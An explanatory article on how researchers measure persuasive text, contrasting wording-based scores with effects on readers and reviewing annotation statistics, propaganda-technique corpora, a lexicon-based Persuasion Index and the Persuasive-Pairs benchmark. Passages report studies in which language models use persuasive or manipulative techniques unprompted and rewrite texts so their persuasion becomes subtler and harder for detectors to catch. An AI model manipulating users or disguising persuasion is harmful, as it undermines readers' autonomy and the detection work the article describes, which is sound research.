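# Measuring the persuasiveness of text: persuasive style and effects on readers

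## Two meanings of "persuasive"

Persuasion is the use of communication to change what other people believe, feel or do. Language models can produce persuasive text on almost any topic in seconds, which makes it more pressing to measure how persuasive that text is. Some researchers study its wording, and others study its effects on readers.

A plain sentence might read, "The town library will close on Sundays unless the council finds more money." A more rhetorical version might read, "Unless the council acts now, our children will find the library doors locked every Sunday, and every librarian in the county warns that worse will follow." What would make the second version more persuasive than the first?

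One answer is based on the wording. The rewrite contains a call for haste, a mention of children, an appeal to fear, a reference to an authority and a probable exaggeration ("every librarian"). Each of these is a rhetorical technique, meaning an identifiable device in a text, and anyone can count them without consulting any library users. The other answer is based on the effect on readers. In this sense, the rewrite is more persuasive if it convinces more people to support the extra spending than the plain sentence does. The rewrite clearly uses more techniques, but nobody knows its effect on readers until somebody asks them. The extra words might persuade parents, bore everyone else and irritate the people who noticed the exaggeration.

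A style-level measure is a score that a person or a program derives from the text alone, while an effect measure is an estimate of how much a text changed people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2024) uses a style-level measure. It defines persuasive language as "a style of writing that aims to influence the reader" through rhetorical strategies and devices, and states that it does not measure whether the influence succeeds.

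People who score how strongly a text aims to persuade usually have only the text, so in practice they infer the writer's aim from the wording. A dry leaflet full of facts may therefore score low even if its writer was desperate to change minds.

### Attempt and effect

Aristotle's view of rhetoric is closer to persuasive style than to effects on readers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002), he defined rhetoric as the ability to see what is possibly persuasive in any given case. He compared the speaker with a physician, who has full command of medicine if he neglects nothing that might heal the patient, even if the patient doesn't recover. A speaker likewise has full command of rhetoric if he sees the available means of persuasion, even if he fails to persuade an audience that is partisan, stubborn or corrupt.

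Aristotle divided the means of persuasion into three kinds: the character of the speaker, the emotional state of the listener, and the argument itself. He thought a speaker had to consider the audience when choosing among them, because arguments made in public had to start from things the audience already accepted. So even on his account, the persuasive potential of a speech depends partly on who hears it, and a list of the devices it uses doesn't fully describe that potential.

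Other ancient writers did define rhetoric by its power to persuade. The Roman teacher Quintilian objected that money also persuades, as do a speaker's rank, a beautiful face and a pitiable appearance, according to ICAR's *Persuasion*, an entry in Christian Plantin's dictionary of argumentation. His objection to the definition also applies to measurement, because an audience that changes its mind after a speech may have been swayed by something other than the words.

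The philosopher J. L. Austin, in *How To Do Things with Words*, drew a distinction that helps separate the attempt to persuade from its effect. He described three acts that a speaker can perform with one utterance. The locutionary act is uttering words with a certain meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in uttering them, such as warning, ordering or arguing. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker may bring about in the listener by uttering them. "He said that", "he argued that" and "he convinced me that" can all describe the same remark, and they report these three acts in order.

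We can distinguish arguing from convincing by testing whether a speaker can do it just by saying so. A speaker can argue that the library should stay open by saying "I argue that the library should stay open", but can't convince a listener by saying "I convince you that the library should stay open". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* applies the same test to persuading, with the same result. Austin observed that we can therefore settle whether a man was arguing "without touching on the question whether he was convincing anyone".

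A speaker may fail to produce an intended effect or may produce an unintended one. Austin thought that almost any utterance could have almost any effect in sufficiently special circumstances. For example, a speaker might convince a listener that a woman is an adulteress by asking her whether the handkerchief in somebody's bedroom was hers, or by stating that it was. Neither sentence contains anything that would appear on a list of rhetorical techniques.

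For Austin, even the attempt depends on a minimal response from the listener as well as on the words. A speaker has not warned an audience unless the audience hears the words and takes them as a warning.

Modern researchers disagree about whether an attempt to influence someone must succeed to count as persuasion. Pauli and colleagues follow the communication scholars Robert Gass and John Seiter, who hold that it need not. *The Psychology of Attitudes and Persuasion* (2021), a handbook chapter in social psychology, similarly calls persuasion "the act of attempting to change the attitudes of another person". This is slightly surprising, since social psychologists are usually the ones who measure the change.

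Daniel O'Keefe, another communication scholar, includes success in his account of persuasion. Worthington's *What is Persuasion?* quotes the summary from O'Keefe's 2016 textbook, which describes persuasion as "a successful intentional effort at influencing another's mental state through communication", where the other person has some measure of freedom. O'Keefe draws on ordinary usage, in which "I tried to persuade her, but I failed" makes sense and "I persuaded her, but I failed" does not. He is describing clear cases rather than giving a strict definition, and he leaves open how much success is enough. The philosophers Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca set a high standard. According to ICAR, they hold that an effective argument strengthens the hearers' agreement until they act, or are at least willing to act when the moment comes.

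The disagreement is unlikely to end soon. *Embracing Divergence* (Gass and Seiter, 2004) cites a 1976 count that found well over 100 definitions of "communication" alone. But the disagreement is less serious than it looks, because everyone involved accepts that trying to persuade differs from succeeding. O'Keefe's argument from usage works for the verb "persuaded" but doesn't settle the meaning of the adjective, since people call a speech persuasive either when it sounds like the work of a skilled speaker or when it wins over its audience. Readers of a study need to know which of the two it measured.

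### Defining a message by its features

*Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks* (O'Keefe, 2003) shows the drawback of trying to avoid the problem by calling a text persuasive only if it persuades. The paper starts with an experiment on length. A researcher gives a long message to some people and a short one to others, then asks them how long the message seemed, to check that the two versions really differed. Their answers can't establish this, because one message has more words than the other even if readers don't notice.

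Researchers often compared "strong" with "weak" fear appeals, and many defined a strong fear appeal as one that arouses more fear. Suppose a researcher shows people two leaflets on road safety, asks how frightened they feel, and labels the leaflet with the higher score the strong fear appeal. The statement "strong fear appeals frighten people more than weak ones" is then true by definition, so no result could contradict it. Even a leaflet full of crash photographs would be a weak fear appeal if it left everyone calm.

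Researchers can still learn from such a study whether frightened readers were also persuaded, but they learn nothing about the leaflets themselves. O'Keefe imagines the advice a campaign designer would get from this research: write something very frightening, "but we don't know what sort of message does that". He recommends defining message types by intrinsic features, such as whether a text includes a metaphor, names its sources or answers the other side's arguments. Researchers can then measure fear separately, as a possible step between the text and the change of mind.

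That gives three links to test: from the text to the fear, from the fear to the change of mind, and from the text to the change of mind. O'Keefe found that researchers on guilt appeals had usually collected the data to test all three links, with guilt in place of fear. They reported that the guilt-laden message made people feel guiltier and whether it persuaded them, but they commonly left out whether the people who felt guiltier were the ones it persuaded. They had treated guilt as a check on the experiment and forgotten that it was supposed to explain the persuasion.

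The same argument applies to "persuasive". If a persuasive text is by definition one that persuaded, the definition already settles whether persuasive texts persuade. To find out how well a style score predicts an effect, researchers need a score they can compute without knowing the effect.

O'Keefe's most consequential example, argument quality, comes from the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed. The model describes two routes to persuasion, which differ in how much the reader thinks about the issue, or "elaborates". On the central route, readers scrutinise the arguments, and the outcome depends on whether their own thoughts about the proposal are favourable. On the peripheral route, readers give the arguments little scrutiny and rely on cues, such as the speaker's apparent expertise or the length of the message, assuming that a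 longer one probably has better reasons behind it. For example, a councillor who must vote on the library budget may want to know what Sunday opening costs, while a passer-by may only notice that librarians are worried.

If the model is right, the same technique can affect readers differently. Citing the librarians could persuade the passer-by but have no effect on the councillor, or even make the text less persuasive once the councillor wonders what exactly they said. Counting the techniques in the text would give the same result for both readers.

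The model predicts that strong arguments matter more as people think harder. Researchers in this tradition identify strong arguments by testing them on readers. They have one group rate a pool of arguments for persuasiveness, build messages from the high-rated and the low-rated ones, and ask a second group to write down their thoughts while reading. A message counts as strong if it evokes mostly favourable thoughts and weak if it evokes mostly unfavourable ones. O'Keefe objects that this leaves unknown what makes an argument strong. Petty and a colleague had described the procedure more modestly, as a gauge of how much people are thinking: if strong and weak arguments persuade equally well, readers were probably not paying attention. The definition works for that purpose, but O'Keefe's objection still applies when someone wants to look at a new text and predict how it will affect readers.

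He admits that his distinction is less tidy than the word-count example suggests. Separating a message's features from its recipients' responses is difficult when the feature is something like meaning. Whether "Unless the council acts now" is a threat, a plea or a neutral report of a deadline depends on how a reader takes it, much as Austin's warnings depend on somebody hearing them as warnings.

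This difficulty also affects style-level measures. To build their Persuasive-Pairs dataset, Pauli and colleagues asked people which of two short texts used more persuasive language, and by how much. These judgements are perceptions, not word counts, and O'Keefe made the same point about studies that define "vivid" messages as those readers perceive as vivid. A writer can learn from a high rating that people notice a persuasive style, but not which phrase produced it. The ratings don't measure persuasive effects either, because raters need not have changed their minds about anything. They are also not quite the same as perceived effectiveness, which is people's judgement of how persuasive a message is or would be.

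### Persuading and convincing

Some authors also distinguish persuading people from convincing them. *Persuading and convincing* (Cattani, 2020) treats these as two ways of changing someone's mind and pairs them with two ways of proving, persuading with rhetorical argumentation and convincing with logical-experimental demonstration. Pauli and colleagues use the distinction to define their own subject. They say convincing uses evidence and logic to get the receiver to reason, whereas persuasion uses rhetoric to influence a more passive receiver and can be sound or unsound.

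Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca instead distinguish persuading from convincing by audience. In their scheme, which ICAR's *To Persuade, To Convince* sets out, a speaker persuades a particular audience and convinces the universal audience, roughly an idealised audience of all reasonable people. This makes convincing a standard for judging arguments, but not much help to an experimenter, who can only recruit particular audiences.

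One reason to draw such a line is that changing someone's mind with an invented quotation harms them, while changing it with good evidence does not obviously do so. A measure of effect alone records the same shift in both cases.

In practice, the line between convincing and persuading is hard to draw. Aristotle counted argument among the means of persuasion, and he thought people were most easily persuaded when they supposed that something had been proved. A false statistic can give that impression as well as a true one. The line also depends on the reader. Suppose the library campaign adds that Sunday is the busiest day of the week. One reader checks the figure, asks whether the visitors would simply come on Saturday, and decides that the closure is a mistake. Another sees a number and assumes that someone has done the research. The first reader seems to have been convinced and the second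 persuaded, both by the same text. In the elaboration likelihood model, the first took the central route and the second the peripheral route. An annotator who has only the text cannot tell which route a reader will take.

An annotator can also check whether a claim is true, whether a quotation is real and whether a conclusion follows from its premises. These checks of soundness need separate evidence, because the number of rhetorical techniques in a text does not show whether it is honest or true.

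### Agreement, random assignment and units of effect

Studies of style depend on people or programs to label texts, so researchers need to measure annotator agreement, the extent to which different annotators assign the same labels. Raw agreement can be misleading because annotators sometimes agree by chance. Suppose two annotators read the same 100 sentences and each marks 20 as appealing to fear, but only 10 sentences are marked by both. They agree on those 10 and on the 70 that neither marked, which makes 80 percent agreement. But two people who each marked 20 sentences at random would agree on 68 percent on average, because most sentences get no mark.

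Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was available beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and is calculated as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle more than two annotators and ordered scales, where a disagreement between "slightly more persuasive" and "moderately more persuasive" counts less than one between opposite ends of the scale. Neither statistic measures whether a text changes readers' minds, since two annotators can agree perfectly about the fear appeals in a leaflet even if no reader believed it.

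A different problem in studies of effects is that people choose what they read. Those who read a library campaign probably liked libraries already, so the campaign may not be the reason they support the library afterwards. Random assignment addresses this by letting chance decide who reads which text, so that the groups differ beforehand only by luck. A control group, which reads nothing or something unrelated, shows what people would have thought without the text.

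The size of the measured effect depends on which groups the researcher compares. Suppose 40 percent of the control group support the extra library money, against 46 percent of those who read the plain sentence and 48 percent of those who read the rewrite. Compared with the control group, the rewrite raised support by 8 percentage points (a 20 percent increase, since 8 is a fifth of 40). Compared with the plain sentence, it raised support by only 2 points, so most of the effect came from telling people about the closure rather than from the rhetoric.

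The smaller difference is also much harder to establish. With 500 people in each group, chance makes each measured difference uncertain by about 6 points in either direction, so only the 8-point difference would stand out from the noise. Reducing the uncertainty to 2 points would take nearly 5,000 people in each group. A study can therefore be large enough to show that a text is persuasive but far too small to detect the effect of its style.

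Many experiments ask for an answer on a scale instead of a yes or no, and measure attitude change by comparing group averages. If the control group averages 50 out of 100 and the readers average 55, the effect is 5 scale points. Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. With a standard deviation of 25, those 5 points are 0.2 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the control group to about its 58th percentile. On a question where people mostly agree and the standard deviation is only 10, the same 5 points would be 0.5 standard deviations, so an effect can look larger in these units just because people's opinions were already closer together.

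## Counting rhetorical techniques in a text

To count rhetorical techniques, researchers first list and define them, give examples of each, and write guidelines for the hard cases. Annotators then mark each span in the texts, the exact stretch of words in which a technique appears. In the rewritten library sentence, an annotator might mark "every librarian in the county warns" as an appeal to authority and "worse will follow" as an appeal to fear.

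Marking thousands of texts this way is slow, so researchers usually have a program do most of the work. The program may be a trained classifier, which learns from spans that people have already marked, or a model judge, which is a language model that labels texts using the list of techniques and their definitions in its instructions. Even with a model judge, researchers need some human labels to measure how often it is wrong.

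### Propaganda in the news

Much of this method comes from research on propaganda. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition in which 44 teams submitted programs to find spans of text in news articles that use propaganda techniques, and to name the technique in each span. The programs were trained and tested on 536 articles in which professional annotators had marked 8,981 spans, using a list of 14 techniques. Loaded language, meaning words with strong emotional implications, was about twice as common as name calling, the second most common technique. The list also includes slogans, flag-waving and the black-and-white fallacy, which presents two options as if there were no others.

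In the 2023 competition, *SemEval-2023 Task 3*, Piskorski and colleagues (2023) used a longer list of 23 persuasion techniques and asked teams to identify them by paragraph instead of by exact span. The European Commission's annotation guidelines, which cover persuasion techniques, genre and framing, draw on a campaign in which more than 30 people labelled about 1,000 documents in six languages and curators merged the individual annotators' labels.

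Agreement is harder to measure for spans than for whole sentences because two annotators can disagree about whether a technique is present, where it starts and ends, and what to call it. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) notes that measuring agreement has become more complex as annotation has expanded from choosing categories to tasks like marking spans. The propaganda researchers used a statistic called gamma, which accounts for each span's position and label and corrects for chance agreement. As with kappa, a value of 1 means perfect agreement.

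Agreement between annotators was low at first. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019), which introduced an earlier version of the corpus with 18 techniques, reports a trial in which four annotators independently labeled six articles. Gamma was 0.34 for the spans alone and 0.31 for spans with labels. The researchers then added a second stage, in which two annotators met with a third person, the consolidator, to settle doubtful cases. In the 2020 corpus, gamma between each annotator and the final labels averaged about 0.6.

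That figure mostly measures how far discussion moved each annotator from their first opinion, because the annotators had helped to write the final labels. Two new annotators with the same guidelines might agree with each other much less. An average can also hide large differences between annotators. In *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes* (2021), the average alpha against the final labels was 0.77, but the three annotators scored 0.91, 0.83 and 0.56.

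### Why longer lists are harder to use

Two annotators will probably agree that "every librarian in the county warns that worse will follow" uses a rhetorical technique. If they must name the technique, one may choose appeal to authority and the other appeal to fear, and neither would be obviously wrong. Each category that researchers add to a list creates more of these borderline cases.

A longer list also takes longer to learn. The 2019 corpus was not crowdsourced because annotators needed so much time to understand and memorise the techniques. Many techniques are also rare, so annotators get little practice with them and classifiers get few examples to learn from. For the 2020 competition, Da San Martino and colleagues therefore cut the list from 18 techniques to 14. They merged straw man (misstating an opponent's view to make it easier to refute), red herring (changing the subject) and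 whataboutism (answering criticism with a charge of hypocrisy) because all three divert attention from the argument. They also merged two techniques that appeal to what is popular or unpopular, and dropped a category for deliberate vagueness.

Merging categories solves only part of the problem. In the trial with four annotators, requiring the labels to match lowered gamma by just 0.03, so most of the disagreement seems to have been about which passages to mark. The trial covered only six articles, which is too few to be sure.

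Researchers have never agreed on one list of rhetorical techniques. Da San Martino and colleagues cite a 1939 list of seven propaganda techniques, a book from 2000 with at least 24 and a Wikipedia article with 67. One reason is that techniques are defined by different criteria. Repetition is defined by its form and an appeal to fear by the emotion it is meant to arouse, while identifying a straw man requires knowing what the opponent really said. Such categories overlap and leave gaps, and researchers can always add another. They also cannot tell from a text whether the straw man and the red herring are two techniques or one. A count of techniques therefore means little without the list used, since the same leaflet may contain three techniques on one list and nine on another.

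Some researchers group the techniques into broader families. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ExTax*, a system for detecting disinformation, sort the 23 techniques of the 2023 competition into six strategies, such as attacks on reputation, distraction and simplification. Four language models take the place of human annotators and vote on whether each strategy is present. Where the models disagree, the system moves the label towards 0.5:

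label = p(1 − αH) + 0.5αH

Here p is the share of models that voted yes, H measures their disagreement from 0 (unanimous) to 1 (evenly split), and α sets how much disagreement affects the label. If three of the four vote yes, p is 0.75 and H is about 0.81, so with α at 0.5 the label is about 0.65. This is a reasonable way to record doubt, but if all four models misjudge what counts as distraction in the same way, H is zero and the mistake enters the training data at full confidence.

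### The Persuasion Index

*Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) uses a program that searches English text for listed words and simple patterns. Once built, the program needs no annotators or model judge. The researchers grouped the Index's 15 dimensions under Aristotle's three means of persuasion.

| Means of persuasion | Dimensions | Examples of what the program looks for |
|---|---|---|
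| Logos (the argument) | evidence, specificity, logic and cohesion, argumentation, opponent's view | percentages, "for instance", "because", "I see your point" followed by "however" |
| Ethos (the speaker's character) | authority and credibility, politeness, commitment, style | "Dr.", "please", "I have already", exclamation marks |
| Pathos (the listener's emotions) | sentiment, impact, engagement, reciprocity, scarcity and urgency, propaganda | angry words, "benefit", "our children", "return the favor", "urgent", "everyone" |

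The dimensions divide into 55 sub-features. Evidence, for example, has separate sub-features for statistics, attribution to a source, and named people, places and organisations. For some sub-features, the researchers used existing resources, such as published ratings of how concrete a word is. For others, they wrote short word lists based on theories of persuasion and used a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to suggest more terms. Three of the researchers checked a sample of 218 suggestions. They rejected 8 of the 52 terms the model had rated high-confidence and 73 of the 108 it had rated low-confidence, so they left out all the low-confidence terms.

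The finished lists are fixed, so the same text always gets the same score, and a user can trace that score back to particular words. Most sub-features use this formula:

score = 1 − e^(−0.5r)

Here r is the number of matches per 100 words (strictly, tokens). One match in 50 words (r = 2) gives a score of 0.63, and one in 200 words (r = 0.5) gives 0.22. The score rises quickly at first and then levels off. Four matches per 100 words give 0.86 and eight give 0.98, so another "because" adds little to the score of a text that already has several. Some rarer cues count only as present or absent. The score for a dimension is the average of its sub-features.

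Because the formula uses density, a single word can greatly affect the score of a short text. The plain library sentence has 13 words, including "unless", which the Index counts as a sign of argumentation. If that were the only match for its sub-feature, the sentence would score 0.98. The rewrite also contains one "unless", but it has 26 words, so it would score only 0.85. On this cue, the plain sentence looks more rhetorical than the rewrite. The phrase "our children", which the Index counts under engagement, would have the opposite effect. The formula makes more sense for paragraphs than for single sentences.

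To validate the Index, the researchers paired texts that scored high on a dimension with texts that scored low. Someone who couldn't see the scores then chose the text in each pair that showed more of that dimension. The choice matched the Index in 249 of 289 comparisons, or 86.2 percent; guessing would give about 50 percent. All 20 choices matched for each of politeness, sentiment and style. For specificity only 13 of 20 did, and guessing would do at least that well about 13 percent of the time. Texts that acknowledged an opponent's view were so rare that the researchers could form only nine pairs, and the choice matched the Index in five of them.

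These comparisons were fairly easy because they paired high-scoring texts with low-scoring ones. They don't show whether the Index can rank two texts with middling scores.

The researchers also split each word list in half at random and scored 1,052 arguments with each half. The two halves gave similar results when averaged over all the arguments, but for individual arguments, the correlation between them was below 0.35 for 28 of the 30 sub-features tested. Low correlations are partly to be expected, since a writer who has used "because" may not need "since". They also mean that the score for one short argument depends heavily on which words are on the list. The Index is therefore safer for comparing large collections of texts than for judging a single leaflet. Gong and colleagues tested whether the Index predicts which arguments people find convincing, and the results varied widely between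 datasets.

### Techniques in everyday conversations

Researchers can also use technique counts to estimate a model's propensity, meaning how often it uses persuasive or manipulative techniques in a given setting. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) did this for conversations in which nobody had asked the model to persuade. The researchers turned each of 40 popular posts from Reddit forums on mental health, politics, marketing and simple explanations into a one-sentence question. A language model played the user in one of 15 styles, such as argumentative, venting or asking for facts, and five models, mostly from 2025, played the assistant. The researchers simulated 6,000 conversations in all, with and without an instruction to be persuasive.

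A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the techniques in the replies using a list of 40. When the models had not been instructed to persuade, it found at least one technique in 7,654 of their 7,657 replies. It found at least one in 63.4 percent of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts. Logical appeal was the models' most common technique, appearing in 68.9 percent of replies, compared with 22.6 percent of human comments. People relied more than the models did on negative emotions and personal testimony.

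The figure of nearly 100 percent is less alarming than it sounds, largely because the list includes techniques so broad that a helpful answer can hardly avoid them. In the examples that the researchers gave the judge, logical appeals include explaining how nicotine patches reduce cravings, and "reflective thinking" includes asking a smoker why they are thinking of quitting now.

The comparison with people is more informative because both sets of labels came from the same list. But the researchers counted techniques per reply rather than per word, which favours longer replies, and they ran the judge at different settings for the two sets.

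Two experts also labelled 53 of the models' replies and discussed their disagreements. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.847 when the researchers pooled all the labels, but 0.597 when they gave each technique equal weight, which suggests that the experts agreed less about the rarer techniques. The judge's precision, the share of its labels that matched either expert's, was 58.3 percent. It scored 98.1 percent on a looser measure, which seems to require only one correct label per reply. So the judge was probably right that almost every reply contained at least one of the listed techniques, but its rates for particular techniques are much less certain.

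The count also depends on the judge. In early tests, GPT-5 mini reported more techniques than the experts did, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reported fewer. The researchers therefore asked for at most three techniques per reply, so a reply with eight techniques gets the same count as a reply with three.

Differences between settings are more trustworthy than the totals, because the same judge labelled all the models' replies with the same list. Encouragement appeared in 53.1 percent of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6 percent overall. When the models had instructions to persuade, framing became 18.4 percentage points more common, and reflective thinking, which means prompting users to think the matter through for themselves, fell by 17.6 points to 3.7 percent.

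Google DeepMind has similarly counted manipulative cues in model output. These counts can show that a model behaves differently in a new setting or after an update, even when the effect on users is unknown. Poungpeth and colleagues caution that a message that contains a technique isn't necessarily persuasive. Their study couldn't test whether the messages persuaded anyone, because its users were simulated and had no beliefs to change.

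### Detecting subtle persuasion

If a model can persuade without obvious techniques, a program that looks for them will miss that persuasion. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, tested this with Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 AI-written texts in English, German, Polish, Italian, French and Russian. They started from human-written texts that earlier projects had labelled as persuasive: news articles, social media posts by diplomats, and arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Four language models then reworked each text in four ways: paraphrasing it, making its persuasion subtler, making its persuasion stronger, and writing a new persuasive text from a short factual summary of the original.

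The same four models also judged whether each text was persuasive, without seeing any labelled examples. The researchers scored them with F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of persuasive texts that a model finds). On the English texts, paraphrasing made almost no difference to F1. Compared with the human originals, F1 was on average 9.75 percent higher for texts that models wrote from a summary, 5.33 percent higher for the strengthened versions and 20.42 percent lower for the subtle versions. The other five languages showed the same pattern.

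The size of the drop varied widely between detectors. On the texts based on English news, GPT-4.1 Mini fell from 0.74 to 0.40, while Gemini 2.0 Flash fell only from 0.76 to 0.65. The detectors weren't very good to begin with. Half of the texts in each test were persuasive, so a program that called every text persuasive would score 0.67. On the human arguments from ChangeMyView, the four detectors scored between 0.62 and 0.67, no better than that program. All four are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may be better at both detecting persuasion and hiding it.

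Human checks suggest that the subtle versions generally still contained persuasion, so its removal is unlikely to explain why they were harder to detect. Two trained annotators read 400 of the English texts, and both accepted 97.69 percent of them on the persuasion criteria. However, the annotators, unlike the detectors, knew what kind of text each one was supposed to be. The study did not measure whether subtle persuasion works better or worse on readers.

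The researchers also compared 196 linguistic features of the English texts. The strengthened versions used more comparatives and superlatives, such as "faster" and "worst". The subtle versions used "might" more often and contained more plain statements. This is a problem for word lists like those of the Persuasion Index, which count hedges as a sign of weak speech under authority but as a courtesy under politeness. Changing "the closure will harm children" to "the closure might harm children" would lower the authority score and raise the politeness score, but neither change would indicate that the writer was trying to be less noticeable.

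Some of the differences had little to do with persuasion. The models generally used more varied vocabulary and repeated fewer words than the human writers, even when they only paraphrased. Modzelewski and colleagues did not try to separate the style of AI persuasion from the style of AI writing in general, so a detector built on these features might identify AI-written text rather than persuasive techniques.

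### Irony, omission and truth

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their word lists handle irony and sarcasm poorly. For example, a resident might write, "Of course, civilisation will collapse if nobody can borrow a novel on a Sunday." A word list may count this as a prediction of disaster, but most readers will see that it mocks the campaign. A human annotator or a good model judge should do better, at least when the context makes the writer's meaning clear.

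Framing can be hard even for people to spot. "The library will close on Sundays" and "The library will stay open six days a week" may describe the same timetable in equally plain words. The first draws attention to what residents lose and the second to what they keep, but neither contains an obvious phrase for an annotator to mark as framing.

Omission is even harder to count because the relevant words are not in the text. Propaganda researchers call presenting only the facts that favour one side "card stacking". Da San Martino and colleagues left it off their list because annotators would have had to compare several sources to detect it. Annotators using that list could therefore find nothing to mark in a leaflet that gives the cost of Sunday opening but leaves out the number of visitors.

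An annotator often can't recognise a straw man without knowing what the opponent said. The Persuasion Index searches for straw men using phrases such as "they claim" and "but actually". Those phrases also appear in fair summaries of an opponent's case, and a writer can misrepresent someone without using them.

The Index also counts invented statistics as evidence. If a campaigner writes that Sunday visits to the library rose by 40 percent, the figure counts whether it came from the library's records or the campaigner made it up.

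A count of techniques also leaves out who is speaking. The library leaflet might come from the librarians, whose jobs depend on the decision, or from an auditor who has spent years recommending cuts. Residents would have good reason to react differently depending on the source, but the count would be the same because the words would be the same.

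## Comparing pairs of texts for persuasive language

Someone who has never heard of a straw man or an appeal to authority can still see that the rewritten library sentence is worded more persuasively than the plain one. Pauli and colleagues relied on this ability when they asked annotators which text in each pair of their Persuasive-Pairs dataset used more persuasive language.

Comparing two texts for persuasive language is easier for annotators than labelling the techniques in each. They don't have to decide where a technique starts and ends, or whether "worse will follow" is an appeal to fear or an exaggeration. Nobody has to work out how many exaggerations equal one appeal to fear. Comparing texts is also easier than rating each one out of ten. Two annotators may give the same text a 6 and an 8, and the same annotator may grow stricter over an afternoon, but they can still agree on which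 of two texts uses more persuasive language.

Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, cite earlier research in which people ranked texts more reliably by comparing them than by rating them one at a time. When the researchers asked models to rate texts from 1 to 9, the ratings clustered around a few numbers. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave most of a set of campaign adverts either a 1 or an 8. Having the models compare pairs produced better scores than these raw ratings, but averaging all nine possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, worked as well or better. The case for comparing pairs is therefore strongest when people do the judging, as they did for Persuasive-Pairs.

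### Building Persuasive-Pairs

Each of the 2,697 pairs consists of a text of 75 to 300 characters and a language model's rewrite of it. The originals came from five collections: news excerpts that use propaganda techniques, clickbait from Twitter, arguments from ChangeMyView, chats in which one person urged another to give to charity, and US presidential debates. The researchers chose texts that already showed some sign of persuasion so that the models could tone it down or build on it.

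GPT-4 wrote half of the rewrites, Llama 3 wrote a third and Mixtral 8x7B wrote the rest. The researchers asked for a more persuasive version of half the texts and a less persuasive version of the others, at about the same length. They suggested devices such as loaded language, emotional appeals and exaggeration. For example, one headline was about a brewery that gives its staff leave when they get a dog, and Llama 3's rewrite began "Get paid to pamper your new pup!"

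Three annotators judged each pair. They picked the text with more persuasive language and said whether it used marginally, moderately or heavily more than the other, giving six possible answers. Ties were not allowed, and "marginally" was meant for pairs they could barely tell apart. All three picked Llama 3's version of the brewery headline, with one answering "moderately" and two answering "heavily". Across the dataset, the three strengths were about equally common.

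Krippendorff's alpha for the six-point answers was 0.61, which is fairly good for such a loosely defined quality, but the researchers' screening of annotators had raised it. They discarded an annotator's batch of 90 pairs if the annotator made more than one mistake on the check questions, or if kappa with another annotator was 0.2 or lower. They redid 15.9 percent of the annotations for these reasons. This screening removes careless workers, but it can also remove careful ones who see persuasion differently, so an unscreened group would probably agree less.

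Annotators agreed more about rewrites meant to make a text less persuasive than about rewrites meant to make it more persuasive. When the models were instructed to be less persuasive, the majority usually chose the original as the more persuasive text. When the models were instructed to be more persuasive, the majority chose the rewrite less reliably, and for the ChangeMyView arguments its choices matched the instructions no better than chance. Labels based on the instructions alone would have been wrong for many of those pairs.

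### From three judgements to a score

To turn the answers into numbers, the researchers gave 1 point for "marginally", 2 for "moderately" and 3 for "heavily". In their benchmark of language models, a positive number means that the original uses more persuasive language and a negative number means that the rewrite does. The score for a pair is the mean of the three annotations:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) / 3

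Suppose three annotators give one pair +3, −3 and +1, and another pair +1, −1 and +1. Both pairs have a mean score of 0.33, but in the first, two annotators are sure of opposite answers, while in the second, all three find the texts hard to tell apart. A score near zero can therefore mean either strong disagreement or little difference between the texts.

Annotators could not answer zero, so if all three choose the same text, the score is at least 1 or at most −1. A score between those values means that they did not all choose the same text, but their separate answers are needed to tell how strongly they disagreed.

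People cannot annotate the output of every new model, so the researchers trained a regression model to predict the score from the two texts. They started from DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model small enough to train on one graphics card. Swapping the texts should reverse the sign of the score but not change its size, so they trained the model on each pair in both orders. They also averaged its predictions for the two orders, after reversing the sign of the second. If the model predicts +1.4 for one order and −1.0 for the other, the result is +1.2 for the first order.

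The researchers tested the model on pairs held back from training. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the human scores, where 1 would mean that both put the pairs in the same order and 0 would mean no relationship. The difference in length between the two texts, used alone as a predictor, reached 0.388. Length therefore helps predict how people judge these pairs, but the model has learned much more than that. It also did well on collections left out of its training entirely.

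The model tends to underestimate extreme differences, so it usually predicts a lower score for a pair that people scored near 3. This makes it more useful for ranking rewrites than for estimating how large a difference readers would see.

Licht and colleagues found that how well such a model performs with fewer than 3,000 training pairs depends on the concept it measures. When they trained the same base model on 2,000 human comparisons, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.89 with human-based scores for fear in comments about immigration, but 0.73 for grandstanding in congressional hearings.

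### Paraphrases and personas

Pauli and colleagues then used the scorer to compare five language models on 200 new texts. Three of the models had written the dataset, and the other two were Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. All five date from 2023 and 2024. Every model could make a text sound more or less persuasive on request. Mistral 7B, the smallest, was worse than the others at adding persuasive language, and Llama 3 was the best at removing it.

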